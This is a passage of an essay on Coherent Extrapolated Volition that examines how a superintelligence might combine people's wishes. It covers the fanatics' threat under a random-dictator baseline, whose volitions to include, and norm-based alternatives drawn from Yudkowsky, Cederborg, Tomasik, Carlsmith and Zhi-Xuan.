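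The first round could also produce something cruel. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness on reflection. The other 80 per cent might then vote to exclude that minority, or to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. As a safeguard, he considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. He won't write a bill of rights into the procedure, because he thinks he would get some of the rights wrong.

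Arbital describes a more complicated check. The AI extrapolates everyone, then checks whether the extrapolated contributors to the project would accept the result. If they wouldn't, it tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI shuts down. These checks can reject a bad total, but someone still has to decide how to calculate the total.

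### A parliament of delegates

Arbital also suggests a way for a committed minority to prevail without a scale for measuring how strongly people feel. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament for someone who is unsure which ethical theory is true. In the version for CEV, each person has a delegate who bargains for that person's extrapolated volition. Delegates can give way on issues they care little about in return for support on those they care about most. People who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could then prevent it, as long as few others wanted it much.

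The ten could also outweigh the sixty in this parliament, by using a larger share of their influence on the question than the sixty do. No one would have to find that the ten feel more strongly. Giving everyone equal influence replaces the common scale, as equal budgets do in Yudkowsky's auction.

Delegates to the parliament must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with a proposal that has 1 per cent of the votes having a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery actually takes place, but the rule stops any 51 per cent from ignoring everyone else. A delegate who refuses every bargain can still vote for her favourite outcome, and the others have to treat that vote as a risk. The negotiation baseline is therefore a *random dictator*, meaning that each person has an equal chance of getting exactly what she wants.

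Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) showed how dangerous this baseline is. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else, the heretics, to suffer as much as possible, and not as a bargaining tactic. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise unless the others agree to a lesser one. The heretics' delegates have to act as if the fanatics' votes might win, so they may accept the lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

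In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave a simple version of it. Suppose fanatics are 1 per cent of the population, and their victory would be worth −100 to everyone else, while victory for anyone else would be worth +1. The baseline for the majority is then

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01.

An outcome worth nothing to everyone else is slightly better for them than the baseline, so the fanatics could demand the whole future in return for not doing harm. Smaller groups can do the same if they threaten something worse. If fanatics are a fraction *q* of the population, the baseline is negative whenever their victory is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as an ordinary victory is good. That threshold is 99 if fanatics are 1 per cent of the population and 999,999 if they are one person in a million.

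These figures show what the majority would *accept*, which may be much worse than what they would have to concede. To see the difference, take a hundred people, one of whom is a fanatic:

| | Value to each of the 99 | Value to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −50 | 0.5 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 1 |
| Random-dictator baseline | −99.01 | 0.01 |

All one hundred people prefer the lesser punishment to the baseline. But they would also all prefer to the baseline a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of the lesser punishment and a good future otherwise. This gamble is worth about −1 to each of the ninety-nine and 0.02 to the fanatic. If the delegates can agree on gambles and choose the one with the highest Nash product for all hundred people, the lesser punishment has a chance of about 3.9 per cent.

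The objection still holds after this correction, because the result is still worse for the ninety-nine than nothing, and a more frightening threat makes it much worse. If the maximum punishment is worth −1,000,000 to each of them, the same method is certain to choose the lesser punishment.

Most of the problem comes from using a random-dictator lottery as the baseline. If failed negotiations instead left everyone with an outcome worth 0, maximizing the Nash product would give the lesser punishment a chance of only one in 5,100, and the ninety-nine would each keep 0.99. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from a random dictator, and that anyone who can't reliably see this problem isn't fit to implement CEV, possibly including himself. But the lottery also gave the opponents of cruelty their bargaining power. A safer baseline would have to protect them without giving the fanatic the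 same power, and someone would have to decide which side deserved that power.

### Is the problem peculiar to the parliament?

Cederborg thinks it isn't. In the comments on *Managing risks while trying to do good* in 2024, he applied the objection to a version of CEV that adds up utilities. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a sect that refuses all compromise, so its members assign the highest possible utility to the future their sacred texts prescribe and the lowest to every other future.

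Suppose a good future is worth 1 to each of the other 999 people, the sect's future −900, and the worst future the AI can imagine −1,000,000. Under range normalisation, each of the 999 loses about 0.0009 of their scale in moving from the good future to the sect's, a total of about 0.9. The sect's member gains 1, so the sect wins. This is the same problem as Bob and the cookies, but with much higher stakes.

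A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* suggested removing Pareto-inferior options before normalising. These are options that everyone could agree to replace with something better. If nobody wanted the worst outcome, this would stop the sect, because the 999 would have a much shorter scale and the sect's future would be near the bottom of it. But a single sadist who wanted the worst outcome more than anything would keep it among the options.

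Cederborg's more general argument concerns any AI that does what a group wants. Suppose Steve is one of billions of people in the group. Some of their preferences are about what should happen to Steve, and he has no meaningful control over which of those the AI adopts. Cederborg thinks launching such an AI would therefore be extremely risky for almost any individual, however its designers define the group's wishes. He also discussed this in a 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. An alignment target is a goal that designers might try to give an AI.

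The argument seems right about procedures that let large majorities decide, but it doesn't hold for groups in general. Under strict unanimity, Steve can block anything that would leave him worse off than the default. But everyone else has the same veto, so an AI that was safe for Steve in this way would do very little.

Cederborg's remedy is to change which preferences count. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat and resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, except that Steve can waive his protection. But someone has to decide what counts as concern for his well-being, since an inquisitor might sincerely believe that burning Steve would save his soul. It is also unclear which preferences are about a person. Clara wants to sell the cottage, which would change Ruth's life,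 but Clara may not be thinking of Ruth at all. And the rule protects only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, so it might not stop a majority from creating new minds to torture. Cederborg presents giving people this kind of influence as necessary for a safe design, not as sufficient.

One defender of CEV replied in the same discussion that any definition we can write down now only roughly approximates the real goal. We shouldn't let an AI pursue an approximation too hard, and we should keep the power to correct it. The defender also argued that if a procedure would lead to disaster, its designers haven't constructed CEV properly.

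That is good advice about how to use an uncertain definition. As a defence of CEV, it has a weakness that Cederborg illustrated with an imaginary designer called John, who wants to build the parliament. Whenever somebody describes a terrible result, John answers that by definition the parliament can't be a bad goal, so his critics must have extrapolated people wrongly. If CEV just means whatever would be right to aim at, no example can count against it, but it also doesn't tell us how to combine anyone's wishes.

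The defender also suggested, more specifically, that an AI could draw boundaries around individuals and small groups and let each one's values count most within its own boundary, much as people now have homes and countries. This would let everyone choose their own pizza toppings and would probably keep the fanatics away from Steve. It would not settle what happens to the cottage, which would have to lie within Ruth's boundary, Clara's, or one they share.

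## Why extrapolate everyone's wishes if no standpoint is neutral?

Anyone who draws boundaries between people, or adds up their wishes, has already decided that all of those people count. CEV's supporters present this decision as impartial because the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and favor nobody's values, not even its builders'. But if no standpoint is neutral, counting everyone is good only relative to someone's preferences. A builder could therefore ask why the AI shouldn't extrapolate only her wishes.

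### The builder's own wishes

The LessWrong user cousin_it, in *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, asked how anyone could sincerely want to build an AI that fulfils anything except their own volition. If Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out humanity's best wishes, why not have it look at Yudkowsky alone and work out *his* best idea for fulfilling them? The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A builder's extrapolated volition includes everything she cares about, including other people's happiness and fairness.
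2. If she would want CEV on reflection, an AI that follows her volition will carry out CEV.
3. If she wouldn't, then by building CEV she would be building something she would reject on reflection.
4. So, judged by her own values, an AI that follows her volition does at least as well as CEV and may do better.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what to say to people who sincerely ask this, except "Don't be evil". cousin_it answered that if a builder doesn't want to be evil, that wish is already part of her volition, so she needs no extra precaution.

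That answer is correct as far as it goes, but step 4 ignores three things. One is that the extrapolation might go wrong. A commenter pointed out that his volition contains a lot of poorly understood material, and imagined having a stroke shortly before the AI read it. A fault in one brain could ruin a future based on that brain alone, but would hardly affect one based on eight billion brains. So the builder has a reason of her own to consult other people. But this is a reason to consult people whose values resemble hers, and a hundred sensible friends might be enough.

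Step 4 also leaves out how other people will react if she builds an AI for herself, and their reaction may be the best reason not to build it.

Finally, the builder may care about how the decision is made. Someone who believes in elections can't satisfy that belief by seizing the government and then doing exactly what the voters wanted. Similarly, a builder may object to one person deciding the future, even if she is that person and her AI would immediately hand power to everybody else. This objection is part of her own volition, as cousin_it could point out, but that means pointing the AI at herself would go against her volition. The challenge therefore shows that any reason a builder has to build CEV depends on what she cares about, not that what she cares about counts against CEV.

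### Not being a jerk

In 2004, Yudkowsky described CEV as his attempt not to be a jerk. Arbital uses this idea to answer the objection that whoever picks a way of combining wishes is really deciding for everyone, so any talk of higher justice is sophistry. A builder who concluded that everything she does is equally selfish and declared herself God-Emperor of the Universe would be a jerk. If she gave everyone a volcano lair because she thinks lairs are neat, she wouldn't be selfish, but she would still be a jerk to people who don't want one. If she extrapolated only her own wishes and those of her friends, they would be jerks to everyone else. CEV's advocates say that doing what everybody would predictably agree on is about the least jerky option she has.

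The God-Emperor's reasoning is bad. All of the builder's choices come from her own values, but that doesn't make them equally selfish. This reply shows that some ways of using power are more considerate than others, which anyone who thinks no standpoint is neutral can accept, but it doesn't show that CEV is neutral.

People also differ in how much they care about being considerate. Clippy doesn't care at all. A man who thinks God forbids giving heretics a say may regard equal weights as a sin, and calling him a jerk gives him no reason he recognises. One commenter on Brian Tomasik's *CEV: a utilitarian critique* says he doesn't care that much about not being a jerk. He would prefer his own extrapolated wishes to control the universe, and supports CEV because he doesn't expect to get that. So fairness is a reason to extrapolate everyone's wishes for people who want to be fair, and its strength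 depends on how much they want it.

Even they may find that fairness supports conflicting choices. Suppose 90 per cent of people would, on reflection, vote for a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital accepts that the builders then couldn't justify handing over control by saying that it was fair to everyone, because it wouldn't be fair to the artificial people. This is why Arbital includes a check by the project's contributors. If that check leads the AI to leave out some people's ruthless wishes, anyone who thinks it's fine to act unilaterally can't reasonably complain.

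That answers the complaint well, but it weakens the impartial framing. Only the project's contributors have a veto, and Arbital suggests weighting their votes by how much they contributed.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Another argument for CEV is that people can agree on a procedure when they can't agree on an answer. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, or one that assumes a compromise halfway between the exponents. But they could agree to let the AI work it out from the evidence, especially if they didn't yet know what it would conclude.

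The electron has a mass whatever the scientists believe, so each of them can expect the evidence to prove him right. If the claim about standpoint is true, two people with different values may have no such common answer to discover. Arbital also calls it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral question, and offers an argument that doesn't depend on their doing so. Suppose Alice wants Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI based on her volition instead of Bob's. They have no reason to unless they expect her volition to agree with theirs more than Bob's does. If she can't show that, extrapolating everybody's volition is a natural *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it.

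This argument holds even if no standpoint is neutral, since everyone relies on their own preferences. But it works best when people know little about how their values differ, and some people know quite a lot. Tomasik cares far more about preventing suffering than most people do, so he can predict that the result will disappoint him. He even thinks that a universe of paperclips might contain less suffering than one governed by humanity's extrapolated values, in which case CEV could be worse for him than no agreement at all. CEV is also based on what people would want if they knew more, so it is slightly awkward that support for it depends on what they don't know.

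A reader of Arbital's account doubts that any one option is obvious enough to end the argument. Alice might propose equal weight for every living person, while Bob wants to include every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, proposes weights based on current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. This doubt may be too pessimistic, because "every living person, equally" is simple and resembles one person, one vote. But even if it is the most obvious option, its obviousness matters only to someone who needs other people's agreement.

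### Taking away the temptation

CEV's designers also wanted to avoid tempting programmers to take over the future. Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they programmed in their own values, they would ask for glorious deaths in battle. If they built CEV instead and looked at the result first, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in it and override it. But if they didn't look, they couldn't catch a mistake that might turn the world into paperclips.

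Modern readers are judging by modern standards when they are glad to imagine the Greeks not interfering. A Greek who suspects that he is wrong about battle has a reason to leave the result alone, but one who is certain, and would still be certain after any amount of reflection, lacks that reason.

A shared target seems more useful for earning trust. Nobody can easily check a builder's promise that the AI will follow her own volition and that her volition is kind. A rule that covers every living person is easier to write down and inspect. Alice, Bob and Carol can agree today on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI, and set up checks to make sure they do it.

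This works only if outsiders can see what the builders are doing. In the discussion of cousin_it's questions, one commenter asked why anyone should believe a secretive team that claims to be working for humanity, since a selfish team would say the same. A builder who agreed to extrapolate everyone's wishes could also still be tempted to look for a method of extrapolation that produced the result she wanted. Tomasik thinks that people have many scattered moral intuitions, left by accidents of evolution and upbringing, and that a small change in which ones the AI emphasises could alter the result drastically.

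### A coalition of people who can object

A blunt answer to cousin_it's challenge is that builders should include other people because they need their help. One commenter compared CEV to any other coalition, in which people work for one another's goals because this helps them achieve more of their own. A mad scientist in his basement doesn't have to compromise with anyone until he needs funding. Another commenter replied that he might then need to compromise with only one rich backer. And if ten people helped a builder, the eleven of them could share the universe without extrapolating the wishes of everyone else.

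Suppose a company and the rest of humanity can either agree on how to divide control of the future or fight over it, and each values a share of control in proportion to its size. If they fight, the company has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, the rest of humanity has a 10 per cent chance, and there is a 30 per cent chance that both lose everything. The company would therefore rather fight than accept an equal split. Both sides do better than fighting under any split that gives the company between 60 and 90 per cent. The Nash product, which multiplies their gains over fighting, is highest when the company gets 75 per cent, which leaves a quarter for the other eight billion people.

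The reader who questioned Arbital's choice of weights makes a similar point without numbers. If the goal is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. But equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

Even if a superintelligence creates enormous wealth, some people's wishes will still conflict, because many people care about what happens in the rest of the world. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with life and someone who wants to keep it empty can't both be satisfied. The reader accepts that enough wealth would remove the need to fight among people who only want happy, normal lives. If one per cent of the future's resources were enough to give each side everything it wanted, an equal split would suit both, and a fight would risk that share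 for nothing.

Bargaining can support equality if fighting is dangerous enough. If the company's chance of winning is only 45 per cent and its chance of losing everything rises to 45 per cent, an equal split is better for it than fighting. Maximising the Nash product would still give the company 67.5 per cent, but haggling over shares might start the fight that both sides want to avoid. A powerful group could then reasonably accept equal weights because they are easy to agree on, but it would want to renegotiate if it became confident of winning.

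Tomasik doubts that those in power will choose CEV, and finds it hard to imagine the US military doing so. He also considers the argument that people who support CEV are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted not to. If other groups reason as he does, his decision to cooperate might correlate with theirs. Tomasik replies that if he started working towards CEV, the others wouldn't suddenly join him. In a later note, he became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, because cooperating means giving up some of what one wants in order to avoid getting nothing. That is a good reason to compromise, but only with people who could otherwise leave him with nothing.

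### Who gets a share from the start?

Tomasik also objects that it is arbitrary to extrapolate the minds of living humans but not those of animals, the dead, people who might have existed or paperclip maximisers. Whichever minds the builders include, they put their own values into the procedure. A commenter replied that CEV still rules out many possible value systems even if its designers haven't settled every detail. That is a fair reply to the charge that the output is completely arbitrary, but it doesn't justify any particular choice of whose minds to include.

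Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out animals:

- If people ought to extrapolate animals, their extrapolated volitions will decide to do so. Including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as a world where they rule over other animals that suffer.
- Animals aren't sponsoring the project and can't withdraw their support. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

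As Arbital points out, the first two reasons could also justify extrapolating only the builders' wishes. If other people's wishes deserve a share, extrapolating the builders' wishes will reveal that, and other people might want terrible things too. The case for including everyone must therefore rest mainly on the third reason, which is about power.

But infants and uncontacted tribes, like animals, have no power over the project. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, and partly because they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and including everybody keeps the rule simple. The first two reasons also apply to many chimpanzees. CEV's defenders seem to appeal to bargaining to leave animals out and to fairness to keep infants in. Someone can consistently hold this mixture of preferences, but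 it is not impartial between humans and animals.

The case against including the dead is simpler. Arbital observes that Leo Szilard, a physicist who died in 1964, can't complain about being left out, and that the living can decide to include him if they think it right. Somebody who believes that satisfying a preference is good in itself can't dismiss the dead so easily. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives an example in which the same difficulty arises with a living person's past preference. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours it. If past preferences count according to their strength, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister's current wish to satisfy one she no longer has.

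Rønnow-Rasmussen adds a more extreme case, a choice between a world of living people who get the experiences they want and an empty world that contains whatever its former inhabitants wanted to exist. The same principle favours the empty world if the former inhabitants' wishes were strong enough. We could avoid this by counting only the pleasure people get from seeing their wishes fulfilled. But then a living woman's wish for rhinos to survive would not count if she never heard what happened to them, and many of people's deepest wishes are like this.

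The claim about standpoint implies that the living owe the dead only what the living care about giving them. That removes the puzzle for Tom, who can ask how much his sister's old wish matters to him now. It also means that anyone writing a will must rely entirely on other people to respect it.

### Future people and copies

Future people raise a further problem because the AI's decisions affect which of them will exist. If satisfied preferences are good and we should add them up, the AI could improve the total by creating billions of people whose only wish is for grass to be green. The philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that this would do any good, because he thinks a satisfied preference is no better than no preference. On his view, called antifrustrationism, what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences, so we should satisfy the preferences of people who exist but have no duty to create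 satisfied people.

Suppose the AI could create a person with a thousand satisfied preferences and one frustrated preference, all equally strong. If we subtract frustrations from satisfactions, her existence adds 999 to the total. On Fehige's view, it makes the world worse by 1, unless she also helps somebody else. That view removes the reason to mass-produce lovers of green grass, but it also implies that no world with people in it is better than an empty one, which many people would find at least as hard to accept. If there is no neutral standpoint, they can reject this implication without endorsing the creation of billions of contented people, since they may care about the lives of possible people in some way that neither rule describes.

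Fehige's view also leaves open how much influence people should have once they exist, which matters if people can copy themselves. In the discussion of Tomasik's critique, a commenter describes a "clone utility monster", someone who clones himself so quickly that his values come to dominate the population. If he and his copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber eight billion people after 33 days. In a small group, far fewer copies can change the result. On the sisters' original scales, letting the cottage had the highest total. If we add one copy of Ruth with the same preferences, keeping the cottage scores 2, letting it 1.8 and selling it 1, so Ruth's preferred option, keeping it, now has the highest total.

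If the AI counted identical copies as one person, the builders would have to decide how different two people must be before both count in full, because copies stop being identical once each spends an afternoon somewhere different. Ordinary population growth raises a similar question. Tomasik asks whether an AI that tried to undo earlier attempts to gain influence would also have to correct for the number of Catholics, since their religion discourages birth control.

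Another commenter suggested that the AI could extrapolate the population as it was before anyone began cloning. Those people would presumably want to prevent a cloning race, so their volition could ban copying or give copies less weight. This seems workable only if nobody knows the cutoff date in advance, since otherwise the race would happen before it. The rule would also give no share of their own to people who came into existence after that date, even if nobody created them to gain influence.

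If CEV is purely a bargain, the weight copies get depends on their power to help or obstruct. Someone who could create a large army of copies would then have a strong claim to a larger share, so a bargain can be far from equal respect.

### A committee of Nobel laureates

If the builders have to choose whom to include anyway, they could choose people they trust. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes starting with winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. Scanning their brains would be much easier than scanning seven billion. They would probably have fewer conflicting goals, which makes a clear result more likely, and according to the post they would probably be more civilised than average. It also argues that they are an obvious choice, and that a group is safer than one person, who might turn out to be a psychopath.

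One commenter objected that Nobel laureates are mostly just cleverer than other people, and CEV already extrapolates what people would want if they were cleverer. There is also little reason to think that great scientists are unusually kind. Another commenter suggested that people looking for moral leaders would be more likely to think of the Pope and the Dalai Lama, but the discussion that followed showed that an obvious choice isn't necessarily a good one.

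In 2004, Yudkowsky had argued against letting programmers choose whom to include by their own definition of wisdom and kindness. He said they would be taking over the world by proxy, and nobody would want programmers from al-Qaeda to do that. The post replies that al-Qaeda should use all of humanity because its own choice would be worse, while the post's author should use Nobel laureates because they would be better than humanity as a whole.

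This is consistent if no standpoint is neutral, though it sounds like special pleading. The author judges both cases by the same values, the author's own. Yudkowsky's argument works only for people who want to follow a rule they would also be happy for their enemies to follow. Many people do, especially when they can't be sure who will end up in charge.

The post calls disenfranchisement a drop in the ocean compared with the joy and suffering at stake. Even if that is right, people who expect to be left out have a reason to build their own AI first. A commenter on Tomasik's critique warns that excluding some people's values could replace careful deliberation with a race, and that the risk of mistakes in a race probably matters more than small differences in values. This seems to be the best argument against the Nobel committee, at least if the excluded people are capable of racing.

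### Are other people's values safer than an AI's?

How much a builder gives up by including everyone depends on how much people would still disagree after reflection. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some familiar reasons for distrusting an AI's values are also reasons for people to distrust each other's. Those reasons go roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently powerful agent will push the world very hard towards whatever it values most.
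2. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases and still favour completely different extremes.
3. The world corrects false beliefs by making predictions fail, but it doesn't correct values in this way, so reflection could lead different agents to very different places.
4. A future shaped by an agent with slightly different values from one's own may therefore be worth almost nothing.

These steps apply to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Yudkowsky has suggested that a future would lose its value if people spent it repeating a single perfect experience or living in machines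 that gave them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of such futures. If they still approved after reflection, they would be about as bad as Clippy from Yudkowsky's standpoint.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a person should trust nobody with unlimited power except her present self, since even reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, because he thinks a great many humans would produce something much better than paperclips. But anyone who uses the argument against AIs has to explain why it fails for humans. The usual answer is that human values would converge on reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

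CEV's supporters have relied on something like this hypothesis. According to cousin_it, one justification for CEV was that extrapolating Archimedes should give similar results to extrapolating a modern American. cousin_it asks what evidence there is that values have progressed since Archimedes' time rather than drifted. A commenter adds that if very different people would all give the same output, it hardly matters whom the AI extrapolates. This is a problem for the impartial framing, because if people's volitions converge, the builder could use only her own and get the same result. If they don't converge, she gives up some of what she wants by including everyone, and she needs one of the other reasons to do so.

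Carlsmith suggests thinking less about whose values are good enough for a dictator and more about how to avoid having one. People can live together without sharing a utility function partly because laws, incentives and limits on power mean they don't have to find out what each would do with total control. He also warns that dividing power isn't enough. If several AIs compete and none cares about humans, the humans may be too weak to bargain for anything. Those with good values therefore need at least enough power to protect themselves.

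One reader replied that if powerful newcomers with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too. But most people are probably better off among eight billion others than they would be among 800 million, although their share of power is smaller. This is a good argument against the view that different values are always a threat. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because people benefit from one another through trade and invention, and a superintelligence might not need anything humans could offer.

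### Agreeing on norms instead

If nobody should have total control, perhaps there is no need to combine everyone's values into a single set. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should instead build many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected could agree on. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others.

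Some of their objections to aggregation are practical. Calculating and maximising humanity's total satisfaction would be impossibly hard, and every developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has incentives not to. They think an attempt would more likely end in a tyranny of the AI's creators' values. They also argue that comparing preferences between people requires a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

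Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already aggregate preferences, often without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train an AI model to produce the kind of outputs that people favour when comparing them. Developers usually pool many people's judgements, and later research found that this amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. If most of the people judging don't notice a certain kind of insult to a minority, the model may learn to repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to people the outputs could harm, or let them veto a use. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could refuse.

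People can use norms to avoid some of the difficulties of finding a common scale. Ruth and Clara might agree, without deciding whose preference is stronger, that either can buy the other's half of the cottage at a price set by an independent valuer. But this norm favours the sister with more money, so the poorer sister might prefer that they take turns using the cottage. They still have to decide what makes an agreement fair.

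Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two standards for a fair agreement: everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, or nobody could reasonably reject it. They lean towards the second, which gives some protection to people with little bargaining power. The first standard requires judging which starting points are fair, and the second requires judging which objections are reasonable. If no standpoint is neutral, these judgements also depend on people's values. Without such judgements, the agreement is only a bargain in which those with more power can demand better terms.

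People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow norms that people *would* agree on. This requires predicting how people would negotiate under better conditions, which is a more limited version of what CEV's AI has to do for everything at once. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own. If it does affect them, disagreement could lead to exploitation or conflict, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least settle on minimal safety standards.

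People can probably agree on norms more easily than on a single ranking of all possible futures. People who disagree about religion often obey the same traffic laws. But governing AI systems by norms requires that there be many systems, none powerful enough to ignore the norms. If one system could decide the whole future, the people negotiating its norms would have to agree on what kind of future it should allow, and so would again have to decide whose wishes counted and by how much.
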